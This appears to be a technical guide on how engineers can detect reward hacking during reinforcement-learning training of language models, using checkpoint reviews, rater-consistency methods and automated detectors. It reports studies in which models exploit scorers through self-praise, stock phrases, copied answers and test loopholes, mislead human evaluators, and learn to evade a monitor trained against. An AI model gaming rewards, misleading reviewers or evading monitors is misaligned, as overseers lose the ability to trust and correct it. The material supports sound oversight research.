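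This method schedules more reviews when the reward is rising quickly. If a shortcut earns a bonus of 0.5 and honest quality is flat, each 10-percentage-point increase in the shortcut's prevalence adds 0.05 to the average reward and triggers another review. But if the bonus is only 0.05, the shortcut can spread from none of the outputs to all of them and trigger only one review. Falling honest quality can also cancel out the bonus, which leaves the average reward flat.

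Reviewers can select only from saved checkpoints, and Biddulph and Carroll note that infrequent saving can skip over intermediate reward levels. They saved a checkpoint every 2, 5 or 10 steps, with the shortest interval in the environment where training converged most suddenly. Selecting checkpoints separately within each run also lets faster and slower runs have different schedules.

### A coarse schedule with triggers

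No single measure is reliable enough, so an engineer can set a maximum interval between reviews and several conditions that trigger an earlier one. The schedule below is an example for a run of 600 steps with a reward between 0 and 1.

- **Every 10 steps:** save a checkpoint, sample the fixed prompt set, and store the outputs and scores.
- **Every 25 steps:** read 20 top-scoring outputs from different prompts, which takes about an hour.
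- **Before training and every 100 steps:** carry out the full review, which takes about ten hours.

The full reviews and the 18 short readings done between them would take about 90 hours. If a shortcut spread as fast as the HealthBench stock phrase, at least one reading would happen while the shortcut appeared in 5% to 50% of the top-scored outputs, and that reading would have at least a 64% chance of including an example. If a shortcut spread as fast as "midnight", there would be only about a 50% chance that any reading happened while it was in that range.

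Triggers can narrow that gap. An engineer might read 60 top outputs as soon as any of these occurs:

| Trigger | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|
| Reward gain | Average reward is 0.05 higher than at the last reading |
| Accelerating KL divergence | Rises by 10% or more at each of five consecutive steps, after passing a minimum value |
| A spreading phrase or structure | Its share of stored top outputs is 10 percentage points above the starting level |
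| Loss of useful score differences | At least half of the prompts have several answers tied for first place |
| A change of recipe | New reward, prompts, learning rate or number of rollouts |

The engineer should adjust the thresholds using past runs. If a triggered reading finds something suspicious, the engineer can go back to the stored outputs from the checkpoints in between, reading a few spaced-out checkpoints first and then more of them around the rise.

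Prime Intellect tracked another possible trigger, the variation in the hidden reward within each group of rollouts. This variation peaked within two steps of the point where hacking took off, because the variance of a yes/no feature with prevalence p is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. The peak therefore comes too late for an early warning, and the hidden reward is unknown in an ordinary run.

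The readings here are evenly spaced because logarithmic spacing leaves long gaps later in training. EleutherAI used roughly logarithmic spacing in its importance-sampling experiment, with checkpoints at steps 1, 5, 14, 27, 53, 74, 145 and 282. This works well when most of the change comes early. But if the step number doubled again, the next checkpoint would come at around step 564, long after self-praise had taken hold in both planted-bonus runs.

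The time a review takes also limits how often reviews are useful. Biddulph and Carroll's training runs lasted between one and ten hours, so a ten-hour review that started partway through one would finish after training had ended. For short runs, the engineer can either pause training at each review or let it finish and use the saved checkpoints to find the best one to return to.

### False alarms from repeated looks

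Frequent reviews also raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an engineer tests at each checkpoint whether a behaviour has become more common, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Comparing every checkpoint with the same starting outputs makes the tests less independent, which usually lowers that figure somewhat, but testing several behaviours at once raises it.

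*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares two statistical bounds, each set to a 10% false-alarm rate. Both stayed within that rate when the researchers checked only once, at a fixed time. Under continuous monitoring, the conventional bound's false-alarm rate quickly exceeded 10%, while the rate for a bound based on betting did not.

A simple version of such a bet shows why. Suppose that a phrase normally appears in no more than 10% of top answers. The engineer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and reads new answers one at a time. The stake doubles if an answer contains the phrase and shrinks to 8/9 of its value if it doesn't. At a true rate of 10%, the average factor is

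0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the engineer checks. If the phrase has risen to 30% of answers, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 24 of them.

Training is supposed to change the policy, so a test that detects any change would be of little use. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a tolerance. Software gives each output a behaviour score, and the test compares two models' scores as outputs arrive. Its false-alarm guarantee applies when the difference is smaller than the chosen tolerance, and under certain assumptions it will eventually detect a larger difference.

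These tests require the engineer to name a behaviour in advance, but a person reading outputs often notices something unexpected. The engineer can treat that first observation as a hypothesis and check it on fresh samples. To do this, the engineer writes down the behaviour and how to count it, draws new outputs from the same saved checkpoint, selects the top ones by the same rule, and counts again. This requires no further training, so the engineer need not wait for the next review.

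Suppose 50 harmless phrases each appear in 5% of top outputs. A particular phrase has a 3% chance of appearing in at least seven of 60 outputs, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 78% if they occur independently. A reviewer who picks out the most frequent phrase will therefore often find an apparent surge. In a fresh set of 60 outputs, that phrase has only a 3% chance of reaching seven again by luck.

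Confirmation also makes repeated reviews much less likely to produce a false alarm. If each review and each confirmation has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Over 20 reviews, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is about 5%, compared with 64% without confirmation. But confirmation can also miss a real change. If a phrase has risen to 15% of top outputs, a fresh set of 60 will contain fewer than seven examples about 18% of the time, so the engineer should keep an unconfirmed phrase on the list for the next review.

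## How can reviewers be kept consistent with one another and over time?

Suppose reviewers find self-praise in 5% of the top-scored outputs in the first week of a run and in 15% in the fourth. Training may have made self-praise more common, but the increase could also have come from a stricter reviewer reading the later outputs, one reviewer gradually becoming quicker to flag self-praise, or the team widening its definition. Measuring agreement between reviewers helps detect differences in strictness, but it can miss a gradual change in one reviewer or a change in the definition.

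### Measuring agreement

The share of outputs that two reviewers label alike is easy to calculate, but it is misleading when a behaviour is rare. Say two reviewers read the same 100 outputs, each flags ten, and they agree on 90. Both must have flagged the same five outputs, and each flagged another five that the other passed. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance if they flagged outputs at these rates but independently:

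kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The value is low because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 outputs that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of shortcuts, wrongly flag 5% of other outputs, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.41 when 5% of outputs contain the shortcut and 0.72 when half do. Kappa will therefore tend to rise as a shortcut spreads, even if the reviewers get no better, so it helps to keep the raw counts too.

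On an ordered scale such as absent, emerging and dominant, *weighted kappa* penalises larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the labels, so confusing absent with dominant is penalised four times as heavily as confusing two neighbouring labels.

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number, and also when each of them has read only some of the outputs, which is the usual situation in a team that shares out the reading. It is

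alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

and it can use ordered labels as well. For the two reviewers above it comes to 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

### Five reviewers and a known shortcut

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether people could label shortcuts consistently, using outputs from four of their planted-bonus runs. These were the three VerInstruct runs with hacking and the HealthBench self-praise run. From each run they drew ten outputs from before onset, ten from around it and ten from after it, then shuffled all 120. Five of the paper's authors labelled every output independently on a three-level scale:

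- **Absent:** the output lacks the shortcut, or contains only expressions that the task naturally calls for.
- **Emerging:** the shortcut is visible but weak or occasional.
- **Dominant:** the shortcut is repeated or template-like and works as a stable way of responding.

The five had first practised on separate examples that didn't count towards the results. For each output they saw the prompt, the response, the type of task and a definition of the shortcut. They could not see the training step, the reward, the period, the calculated onset, software detectors' predictions or the other authors' labels.

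| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average agreement between two reviewers | 85.1% |
| Average weighted kappa | 0.874 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.897 |
| All five chose the same label | 85 of 120 outputs |
| At least four did | 101 of 120 |
| At least three did | 120 of 120 |

The reviewers disagreed on 35 outputs, and 34 of these disagreements were between adjacent levels, which weighted kappa penalizes less than larger ones. If the authors used the three labels about equally often, their unweighted kappa would be about 0.78. Sixteen of the disagreements were between absent and emerging, the boundary where a new shortcut first shows up.

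The agreement is good, but the task was easier than early warning. The reviewers knew which shortcut to look for, so the audit doesn't show that they would have discovered an unknown one. They had also written the paper, and a third of the sample came from after onset, so there were many hacks to find. Most early outputs in an ordinary run would be clean, and the same people might get a lower kappa on them. The published statistics measure how far the labels agreed but don't show whether they rose after onset.

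### How a reviewer's standard moves

Researchers who study exam marking have worked on this problem, known as *rater drift*, for decades. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, studied a clinical exam at Keele University's medical school. Examiners scored live students and, in between, films of other students. Some examiners saw a given film early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the same films averaged 19.9 points when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late, so the examiners had become stricter.

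The drift appeared in the repeated films but not in the average scores for the exam as a whole. That is the reason to give checkpoint reviewers *anchor items*, which are outputs with agreed labels that return in every round.

Drift goes in both directions, so no standard correction would work. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station and another in which they fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups. They also looked for *contrast effects*, in which examiners mark a performance down because the previous ones were good, or up because the previous ones were poor. Earlier experiments had found a moderate effect, but they found none in the exam they studied. Contrast could still affect a reviewer who reads a mild case of self-praise after three blatant ones.

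Over longer periods, raters may also move towards one another. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that it drifted towards the mean. Reviewers who converge will agree more often even if they converge on the wrong standard, and if two reviewers drift in the same direction, kappa may not change.

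Drift can also be too small to matter. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the testing company Measurement Inc., reports that the cumulative effect of drift on students' results was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Scoring had become slightly stricter on short English answers, and results for essays were mixed. A checkpoint review is more vulnerable to drift than an exam, because one or two people may label a single behaviour and the trend in their labels is the result. If 20% of top outputs contain mild self-praise, and a reviewer flags a quarter of these in the first week and three quarters in the fourth, measured prevalence rises from 5% to 15% although the policy hasn't changed.

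Telling reviewers that they have become too strict or too lenient may not be enough to keep them consistent. *“On the same page”?*, a study of examiners in clinical assessments, found no evidence that feedback on their severity reduced the differences between them. After receiving it, the examiners estimated their own severity less accurately.

### When the written criteria change

Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a fault, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls *criteria drift*. The researchers watched nine experienced practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns grading criteria into automatic checks. In the standard task, a model picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, and participants graded its outputs as good or bad while thinking aloud.

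Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant said of such decisions, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Trying to be consistent could also make grading less honest. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades.

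The sample was small and nobody used the tool for more than 40 minutes. But the researchers doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. Outputs keep changing during a training run, so reviewers always have a reason to revise their criteria.

Reviewers who quietly reinterpret an existing category pose a greater risk to early warning than those who add a new one, because the change is harder to notice. If most answers now end with self-praise, a reviewer may start to treat mild cases as normal and flag only extreme ones. Measured prevalence could then stay flat even as more answers use the shortcut.

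### A labelling procedure

The following steps deal with all three problems:

1. Before training, write a codebook that defines each category, with examples that clearly qualify, clearly don't, and only just do. Date every later change and give the reason for it.
2. Have reviewers practise on outputs with agreed labels and discuss where they differ.
3. At each review, shuffle the outputs from different checkpoints and mix in anchor items that look like the rest.
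4. Give a random 20% of the outputs to a second reviewer, who labels them independently.
5. Ask reviewers to describe anything odd in a free-text field before they go through the categories.
6. Check the anchor items and double labels before looking at the trend.
7. After adding or redefining a category, relabel stored outputs from earlier checkpoints.

The free-text field comes first because a checklist directs reviewers' attention to what the team already expects. If reviewers describe answers to several unrelated prompts as ending "like a customer-service email", the team has a candidate for a new category.

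English exam boards use anchor items, which they call *seeds*. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), senior examiners choose real answers and set the marks for them before live marking starts. Each examiner then receives these answers at unpredictable times. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) says that if an examiner gives a seed a very different mark, the board may pause or stop them, retrain them, and check and correct their earlier marking. Checking and correcting earlier work matters most for checkpoint review, because earlier labels are the baseline for later ones.

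A few anchor items detect only large shifts. Suppose each round includes ten anchors that contain a shortcut, and the engineer flags any reviewer who catches six or fewer. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of such cases has about a 1% chance of being flagged. If the catch rate slips to 60%, the chance rises to 62%, but if it slips only to 80%, the chance is just 12%. To detect smaller shifts, the engineer has to combine results from several rounds. Some anchors also need replacing over time, since reviewers may come to recognise them.

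How the engineer picks old outputs for relabelling can make a reviewer's standard seem to have drifted when it hasn't. Suppose 10% of outputs contain a shortcut, and a reviewer catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The engineer picks 50 outputs that the reviewer flagged and 50 that the reviewer passed. If the reviewer rereads them by the same standard and makes fresh random mistakes, the number of flags drops from 50 to about 30, which looks like a loosened standard. Over a third of the original flags were mistakes, and the reviewer repeats few of them.

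Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this kind of rescoring for the testing organisation ETS. They found the usual before-and-after comparison unreliable. It worked better to take the responses that had received a given score and compare their later rescores with second scores from the original occasion. In checkpoint review, the double labels supply those second scores. Anchors labelled by a panel avoid the problem if the engineer compares each reviewer's results on them across rounds.

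*The layer of lesson preparation delegated to AI predicts classroom discourse quality*, a study of maths teaching, used six coders with a common manual and had a second coder independently label 179 lessons, a fifth of the material. Kappa was 0.72 for the level of individual questions. For the number of higher-order questions in a whole lesson, agreement was 0.887 on a different scale where 1 is perfect, because some of the individual disagreements cancelled out. Errors can also cancel out in an estimate of shortcut prevalence, provided that reviewers err in both directions. The researchers spread each coder's work evenly over four waves of recording so that a change of coder wouldn't look like a change in teaching. Review teams can spread each reviewer's work evenly over checkpoints for the same reason.

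In the illustrative ten-hour protocol, a second reading of 20% of the outputs adds about two hours, and 20 anchor items add one hour. Relabelling earlier outputs takes longer. If a team adds a category after six full reviews, rereading 60 top outputs from each takes about six hours at a minute per output. Without this rereading, the new behaviour would seem to have begun when the team added the category. The team can save time by starting with every second review.

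### What hiding the step and the score costs

A reviewer who knows the training step may expect more exploitation late in the run and therefore flag more outputs. Suppose 30% of outputs are ambiguous, and the reviewer flags 35% of these when they come from an early checkpoint but 65% when they come from a late one. This bias alone would raise measured prevalence from 10.5% to 19.5%. Seeing the score can also bias a reviewer, since a perfect score may make an answer seem better than it is or make a suspicious reviewer look harder for faults.

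But hiding the training step and the score removes two of the best clues. Without the step, a reviewer can't see that a phrase such as the "feel free" closing is spreading. Without the score, a reviewer can't tell when a weak answer received a perfect score, which points to a flaw in the scorer. The five authors in the audit could manage without either clue because they had a definition of the shortcut in front of them.

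Reviewers can avoid most of this by reading the outputs twice. They first label the shuffled outputs without seeing training steps or scores, and the engineer locks those labels. They then see the same outputs in training order with their scores, and note anything that seems to have changed or to earn more reward than it deserves. Another reviewer, who doesn't know which training step each output came from, counts the suspected behaviour in fresh outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a convincing case for onset should contain earlier outputs in which the shortcut is weak or missing, a period in which it rises sharply, and later outputs that are still rewarded for it.

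Even in the first reading, reviewers can make some comparisons if each prompt's answers appear side by side in random order. For example, they can see that two of four answers end the same way. However, they may guess the order from length or style. To test for this, the engineer can ask them which of two answers came from the later checkpoint. If they are right 80% of the time instead of about 50%, they are effectively no longer blind to the training step.

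### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

Two reviewers with the same blind spot can have a kappa close to 1 and still miss every case of a shortcut. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found such a shared weakness in language models acting as reviewers. Fourteen models checked one another's feedback on buggy programs, and most accepted at least 96% of the correct outputs but caught less than a quarter of the wrong ones. Even if two such models erred independently, both would accept a wrong output more than half the time.

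Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model could make human reviewers worse at judging its outputs. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, which are small and old by current standards. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a reward model built for this task or a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests.

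The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten computing and engineering students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and didn't tell the evaluators whether an output came from before or after training. They knew the correct answers, so they could calculate how often the evaluators were wrong.

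| Task and reward | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed, so reviewers comparing the two models as checkpoints would have reported progress. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed the full set. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence.

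A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes how normal this training was. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the argument was true. The critics reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer policy, reasoning before the answer, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the exploitation disappeared.

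The effect also disappeared when the critics kept the newer set-up but cut the passages again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The code had also truncated about a third of the problems in the programming task. But the critics say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. On the same page, the original authors reply that truncation is common in popular training software. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check long sources.

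The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training produces this effect and puts the size of the effect in doubt, but it doesn't undo the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The experiment is still a useful warning for checkpoint review because neither the reward model nor the reviewers could fully check answers against the passage. The reward model wasn't given the passage, and the reviewers had three minutes for a text that averaged about 5,000 tokens and takes around 15 minutes to read. Adding more reviewers under the same limits would have produced more agreement without making them much more accurate.

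Reviewers need some evidence that the scorer lacks, such as the source document, new test inputs for code, or the judgment of an expert with no time limit. The labels of anchor items should be based on the same kind of evidence, or reviewers will only learn from them to repeat the team's mistakes. It also helps to have an expert check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers passed.

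## How well can software do the reading?

The full review described earlier takes a person more than ten hours and covers 286 outputs. Searching an entire training log with software costs a few cents. In one detailed test, a language-model agent estimated when a planted shortcut began and was within 16 steps in five of six runs. However, it searched the logs only after the runs had finished, and it sometimes misidentified the shortcut.

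### How the detection agent searches a log

Wang, Hao and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) and tested it on the six planted-bonus runs in which hacking occurred. RHDA is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses what to look at next.

The agent searched a copy of the training log that gave each rollout's step, prompt, output and total score, along with the task's rubric. The researchers removed everything that would give the answer away, including the clean grade, the bonus and their own rules for spotting the shortcut. They also rescaled each run's scores so none exceeded 1. If the highest total in a run was 1.5, a perfect honest answer appeared as 0.67 and a perfect answer with the shortcut as 1. The agent couldn't tell how much of a score came from the bonus.

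RHDA has four groups of tools. One fetches outputs from a chosen step. Another measures surface features, finds words that go with high scores, and checks for signs of known kinds of reward hacking. A third runs Python code that the agent writes, so the agent can count a phrase that nobody listed in advance. The agent uses the last group to record and revise hypotheses and to issue the alert.

A successful search usually goes like this:

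1. **Broad sweep:** sample outputs from early, middle and late in the run.
2. **Candidate shortcut:** pick out a pattern that has become more common, especially among high-scoring outputs.
3. **Bracketing:** measure the pattern at a few steps to find one where it is rare and a later one where it is common.
4. **Local narrowing:** check the steps in between more closely.
5. **Alert:** report the onset step with supporting examples, or finish without an alert if no candidate holds up.

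In one search of the HealthBench run with the stock closing phrase, the agent noticed "feel free" in the broad sweep, counted it at several steps, scanned the steps where it was becoming more common, and reported an onset at step 91. This matched the onset the researchers had identified, the reference for this test. Self-praise has no fixed wording, so the agent relied more on reading high-scoring outputs to find it. It reported step 480 for the VerInstruct run, where the reference was 478.

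### The comparison over six runs

The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on four models. Claude Code had the same files and could write its own analysis scripts, but it lacked RHDA's specialised tools.

Two simpler monitors read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step in isolation. Both received the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and one also received the score.

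| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 | – |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 in three runs | 3 | $0.003 |
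| Fixed monitor with score | 300 in three runs | 3 | $0.003 |

The error is the distance between the reported onset and the reference date, summed over the runs. The costs are averages over four of the six runs.

The best version of RHDA and the best version of Claude Code used the same language model, so the difference between 120 and 198 steps probably comes from the tools and the search procedure. But 82 of RHDA's 120 steps came from the run with the three-part format, which spread so gradually that the reference date could reasonably be anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Claude Code came closer than RHDA on that run, but 104 of its 198 steps came from the VerInstruct lexical run. Six runs are too few to rank the better agents confidently.

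The fixed monitors did much worse. They missed all three HealthBench runs, including those with the stock phrase and the polite closing, which are hard to spot without comparing checkpoints. Access to the score led to no additional detections, and the error on the other three runs rose from 217 to 300 steps. The fixed monitors were also inconsistent. Across repeated trials, the first monitor's dates had a standard deviation of roughly 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

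This comparison doesn't show how much of RHDA's advantage comes from comparing checkpoints, because RHDA also read far more. It used about 1.7 million tokens per run, while the fixed monitors used about 0.1 million and read only 48 outputs.

The price depends mainly on the model. Claude Code with Opus used fewer tokens than RHDA but cost over 30 times as much. Even so, its $1.56 cost is negligible compared with paying a reviewer for ten hours.

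### What happens when the agent looks at too few checkpoints

Wang, Hao and colleagues also limited how many tool calls RHDA could make. With very few calls, it tended to date self-praise on VerInstruct and the stock polite closing on HealthBench near the end of the run, when almost any sample would contain them. On the format run, it usually gave no alert. Higher limits generally brought the dates closer to the reference, though not steadily. For the HealthBench closing, some medium limits produced dates that were too early, perhaps because the agent confused the phrase with a general drift towards longer or more helpful-sounding answers.

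An early trial with another model, Qwen3-235B, shows the problem most clearly. The agent compared the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run and correctly concluded that the policy was hacking, but it put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, when the reference onset was step 116. An engineer who trusted that date and restored a checkpoint from step 600 would have got a policy that had been exploiting the judge for almost 500 steps. The researchers left this trial out of the scored comparison.

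They recommend that human auditors work in the same way as the successful searches. Suppose an auditor suspects a closing phrase in a run of 600 steps, with outputs stored every 10 steps. The auditor first counts the phrase among the top-scored outputs at five widely spaced checkpoints:

| Step | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the phrase | 2% | 3% | 5% | 48% | 70% |

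The share rises between steps 300 and 450. To find where it first reached 10%, the auditor repeatedly halves that interval, counting at step 380 (30%), step 340 (6%), step 360 (17%) and step 350 (11%). This takes nine counts in total instead of 61. The auditor then reads the outputs around step 350 closely. With 60 outputs per checkpoint, the difference between 6% and 11% is about three outputs, so the true crossing point could easily be a checkpoint or two away.

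### Right date, wrong shortcut

RHDA was often better at dating behaviours than at describing them. The version with Qwen3.5-397B dated self-praise on HealthBench to step 459, one step before the reference, but labelled it a format template. The version with Qwen3.5-plus quoted the "feel free" closing as evidence but labelled it length inflation. Claude Code with Sonnet had a larger total error but described the stock phrase and the polite closing correctly.

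A wrong label can lead an engineer to fix the wrong flaw in the scorer. If the engineer told the judge to ignore formatting when the real shortcut was self-praise, the policy would still earn extra reward for praising its own answers. Removing the suspected feature from some answers and rescoring them, as described earlier, would reveal the mistake.

The test was also easier than giving early warning, because RHDA had the whole log and could use outputs from step 600 to work out what to look for at step 90. During a live run, the later outputs don't exist yet. A more realistic test would give the agent a log that stops at step 50, then one that stops at step 75, and so on, and record when it first raises an alert.

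The comparison gives no false-alarm rate either, because the researchers scored only the six runs with hacking, not the two without it. An engineer can roughly estimate the rate by shuffling the step numbers in a log. This removes any trend over time, so any onset the agent then reports is a false alarm.

Finally, each run had one planted shortcut that left visible traces in the text. The agent might do worse with several shortcuts at once, or with one that left fewer traces.

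### Outliers in a reward model

Some methods look for exploitation in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose, as well as for training. A reward model usually converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and then converts that into a score. InfoRM learns a compressed representation by maximising

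information about human preference − β × other information about the text

where β sets how strongly training discourages irrelevant detail.

The researchers record these representations for answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. They then measure how far each later answer is from that group using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much the group varies in each direction.

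Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An answer 10 units from the average on the first number has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. An answer 5 units from the average on the second has a distance of 5, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance. If the starting group is normally distributed, fewer than one in 100,000 of its answers would have a Mahalanobis distance that large.

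The method flags answers that would occur less than 1% of the time in the starting group and uses the share of flagged answers as the warning signal. That share should be around 1% if the policy hasn't changed, and a sharp rise suggests exploitation.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed known faults, such as excessive caution, repetition or failing to address the question. The hacked answers lay far from the starting group, while the trained models' other answers stayed close to it. When training used an ordinary reward model, the flagged share started low, then climbed abruptly. The researchers report that this signal can also guide early stopping, where training ends when the share starts to climb.

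The signal depends on InfoRM's compressed representation. In an ordinary reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers. An engineer would therefore have to train an additional reward model, but could use it only as a monitor. The researchers used InfoRM this way to examine policies trained against other reward models.

An outlier may not be reward hacking, because a policy that learned a useful new way to solve problems might also move away from its starting group. GPT-4 worked from a list of known faults, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it can find unfamiliar ones.

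### Gradient fingerprints

A model may copy an answer leaked in its prompt and then write plausible working to go with it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to detect this from the *gradient*, the direction in which the model's weights would change to make a particular response more likely. They expect copying and genuine reasoning to involve different computations and so produce different gradients.

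The method computes gradients in the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, then compresses them into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reader labels the 16 examples nearest the centre of each group, and the method scores every other response by its distance from the two centres.

The researchers tested it on three tasks. For the first two, maths and coding problems, they hid the correct answer in the prompt. They counted a response as hacked if it was correct with the true hint but wrong with a false one. The third task was multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can answer correctly by guessing. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

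The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Task | Fingerprints | Truncated reasoning | Model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |

The truncated-reasoning method cuts the model's reasoning short to see how early it can give the answer, since a model that copied the answer needs little reasoning. In the early steps on maths, this method scored at most 53% and the text reader at most 43%, while fingerprints scored 75% at step 10. The text readers were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models, and the researchers don't claim they are the best that text monitoring can do.

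"Early" here means before hacking became dominant. At step 5 on maths, even the group with fewer hacks was about 20% hacks, so this result doesn't show that fingerprints can find a shortcut that appears in only 1% of outputs. The method always splits the outputs into two groups and treats one as hacked, even if the policy isn't hacking at all. Its accuracy also fell once over 90% of responses were hacked, because the algorithm tends to make groups of similar size.

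GPT-5.3 stood in for a human expert reader in these tests. On code, it labelled at least 94% of the examples from the more honest group as honest, but the false-hint test found that only 55% to 59% of the whole group was honest. GPT-5.3 still identified the more honest group each time, since only about 9% of the other group was honest. An engineer could use the fingerprints to choose which outputs to read first, but shouldn't assume that every output in the more honest group is honest.

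### A monitor prepared on an earlier checkpoint

Gradient fingerprints require someone to label examples from the checkpoint under review. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor before the policy had learned to hack, then used it unchanged on a later checkpoint.

One experiment used GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. For instance, a program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The original model used them anyway in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, an automatic check flagged 970.

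To train the monitor, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code. Roughly half used a loophole, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter solved the problem without mentioning one. The researchers ran these texts through the original GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its internal activity. The monitor learned to summarise the activity at each *token* (a word or part of a word) in 128 numbers, one of which indicates hacking.

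Among 553 responses from the later checkpoint, the monitor flagged every hacked response and 14 that the automatic check had labelled honest. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about exploits, including one that settled on a loophole but ended before giving any code. A randomly chosen hacking token had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking token. That figure excludes passages where the model only considered a loophole, which are probably the hardest to classify.

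The 14 false alarms amount to about 5% of honest responses, if hacking was as common in this sample as in the full set. Early in a run, when hacks are rarer, the same rate would make a larger share of the flags false. If 1% of 1,000 outputs are hacks, a monitor that catches all ten would also raise about 50 false alarms, so only one flagged output in six would be a hack. But someone reading outputs at random would find only one hack in 100, so the monitor would still save a lot of reading.

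The experiment covers one training run and three loopholes that the researchers knew in advance. They had also read responses from the later checkpoint before designing the instructions for the artificial examples, so the preparation wasn't completely blind.

Using the monitor in training can also stop it from detecting hacking. In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the policy directly to lower the monitor's score. By step 720, known hacking responses no longer triggered the original alarm when the researchers ran them through the new model. When they used the monitor to reduce the reward instead, it still detected nearly all of these responses. An engineer who wants an independent warning should keep at least one monitor out of training.

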